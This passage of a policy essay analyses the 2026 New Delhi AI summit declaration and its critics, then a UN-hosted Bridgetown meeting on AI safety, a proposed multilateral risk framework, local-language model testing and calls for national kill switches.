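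The list is also more representative than Bletchley Park's, with twelve African countries, up from three in 2023. It includes Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Mexico and Egypt, which were all absent from the first summit, but not Pakistan, Vietnam, Nigeria or South Africa.

The text is cautious. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" covers security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Even the Paris statement had a short paragraph on safety. Leaving out safety may have made the declaration easier for Washington to accept, given Vance's speech in Paris, but it can hardly have addressed Britain's complaint that the Paris text neglected national security.

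In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis objects that the declaration has no enforceable safety standards and no concrete means of dealing with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs. The declaration also leaves out the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the dialogue that was due to open in Geneva that July. Marília Maciel saw a retreat from even modest collective ambition, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. She also worried that the many new charters and platforms would duplicate existing work and lack follow-through.

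Sharma sees the generic wording as necessary to get so many governments to agree. Komaitis also makes some allowance, noting that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, and he credits New Delhi with putting countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America at the centre of the discussion. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast who attended all four summits says half a million people came to New Delhi and talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. He regards this as a necessary part of the safety agenda rather than a dilution of it.

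He has a point about participation, because people who have never had a say in safety rules have little reason to support them. But the declaration gave its new participants nothing they could use to hold a developer to account. The summit could have invited more countries and still addressed severe risks, as the Seoul ministers had done in a text that India, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed.

The common text did not soften the rivalry between the United States and China for long. India joined Pax Silica at the same summit, and by July Brookings had published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

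### Bridgetown, November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted a special meeting in Bridgetown that again made safety the main subject of an international summit. The meeting was separate from the series that began at Bletchley Park, which Switzerland will host next. Barbados had not endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

The meeting started from the premise that AI risks cross borders more easily than the means of handling them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that many governments also lack the capacity to test models companies have developed elsewhere.

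Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wanted ready within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's proposed elements, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help putting these into practice. Gill stressed that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

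Several parts overlap with what Akbaruddin had wanted from New Delhi. Guterres asked for openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, and he again proposed a global fund for AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants suggested regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South, but neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reports any money pledged to the fund or the pools.

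Testing in local languages may be the most practical of the offers. The UN's scientific panel had reported the day before that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A small team of native speakers can look for such failures through an ordinary paid account, without a data centre or access to the model's internals. The team would still need a good method from outside and a developer willing to fix what it finds.

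Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted stronger powers. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this had to be "a condition of the sale". Such a switch could stop a faulty system in a Barbadian hospital, but not an attack by an agent running in another country.

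It would also depend on bargaining power. President Macron told the meeting by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. That is one way to enforce a voluntary code, and the European Union has a large enough market to try it. But Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would probably have to negotiate alongside its neighbours.
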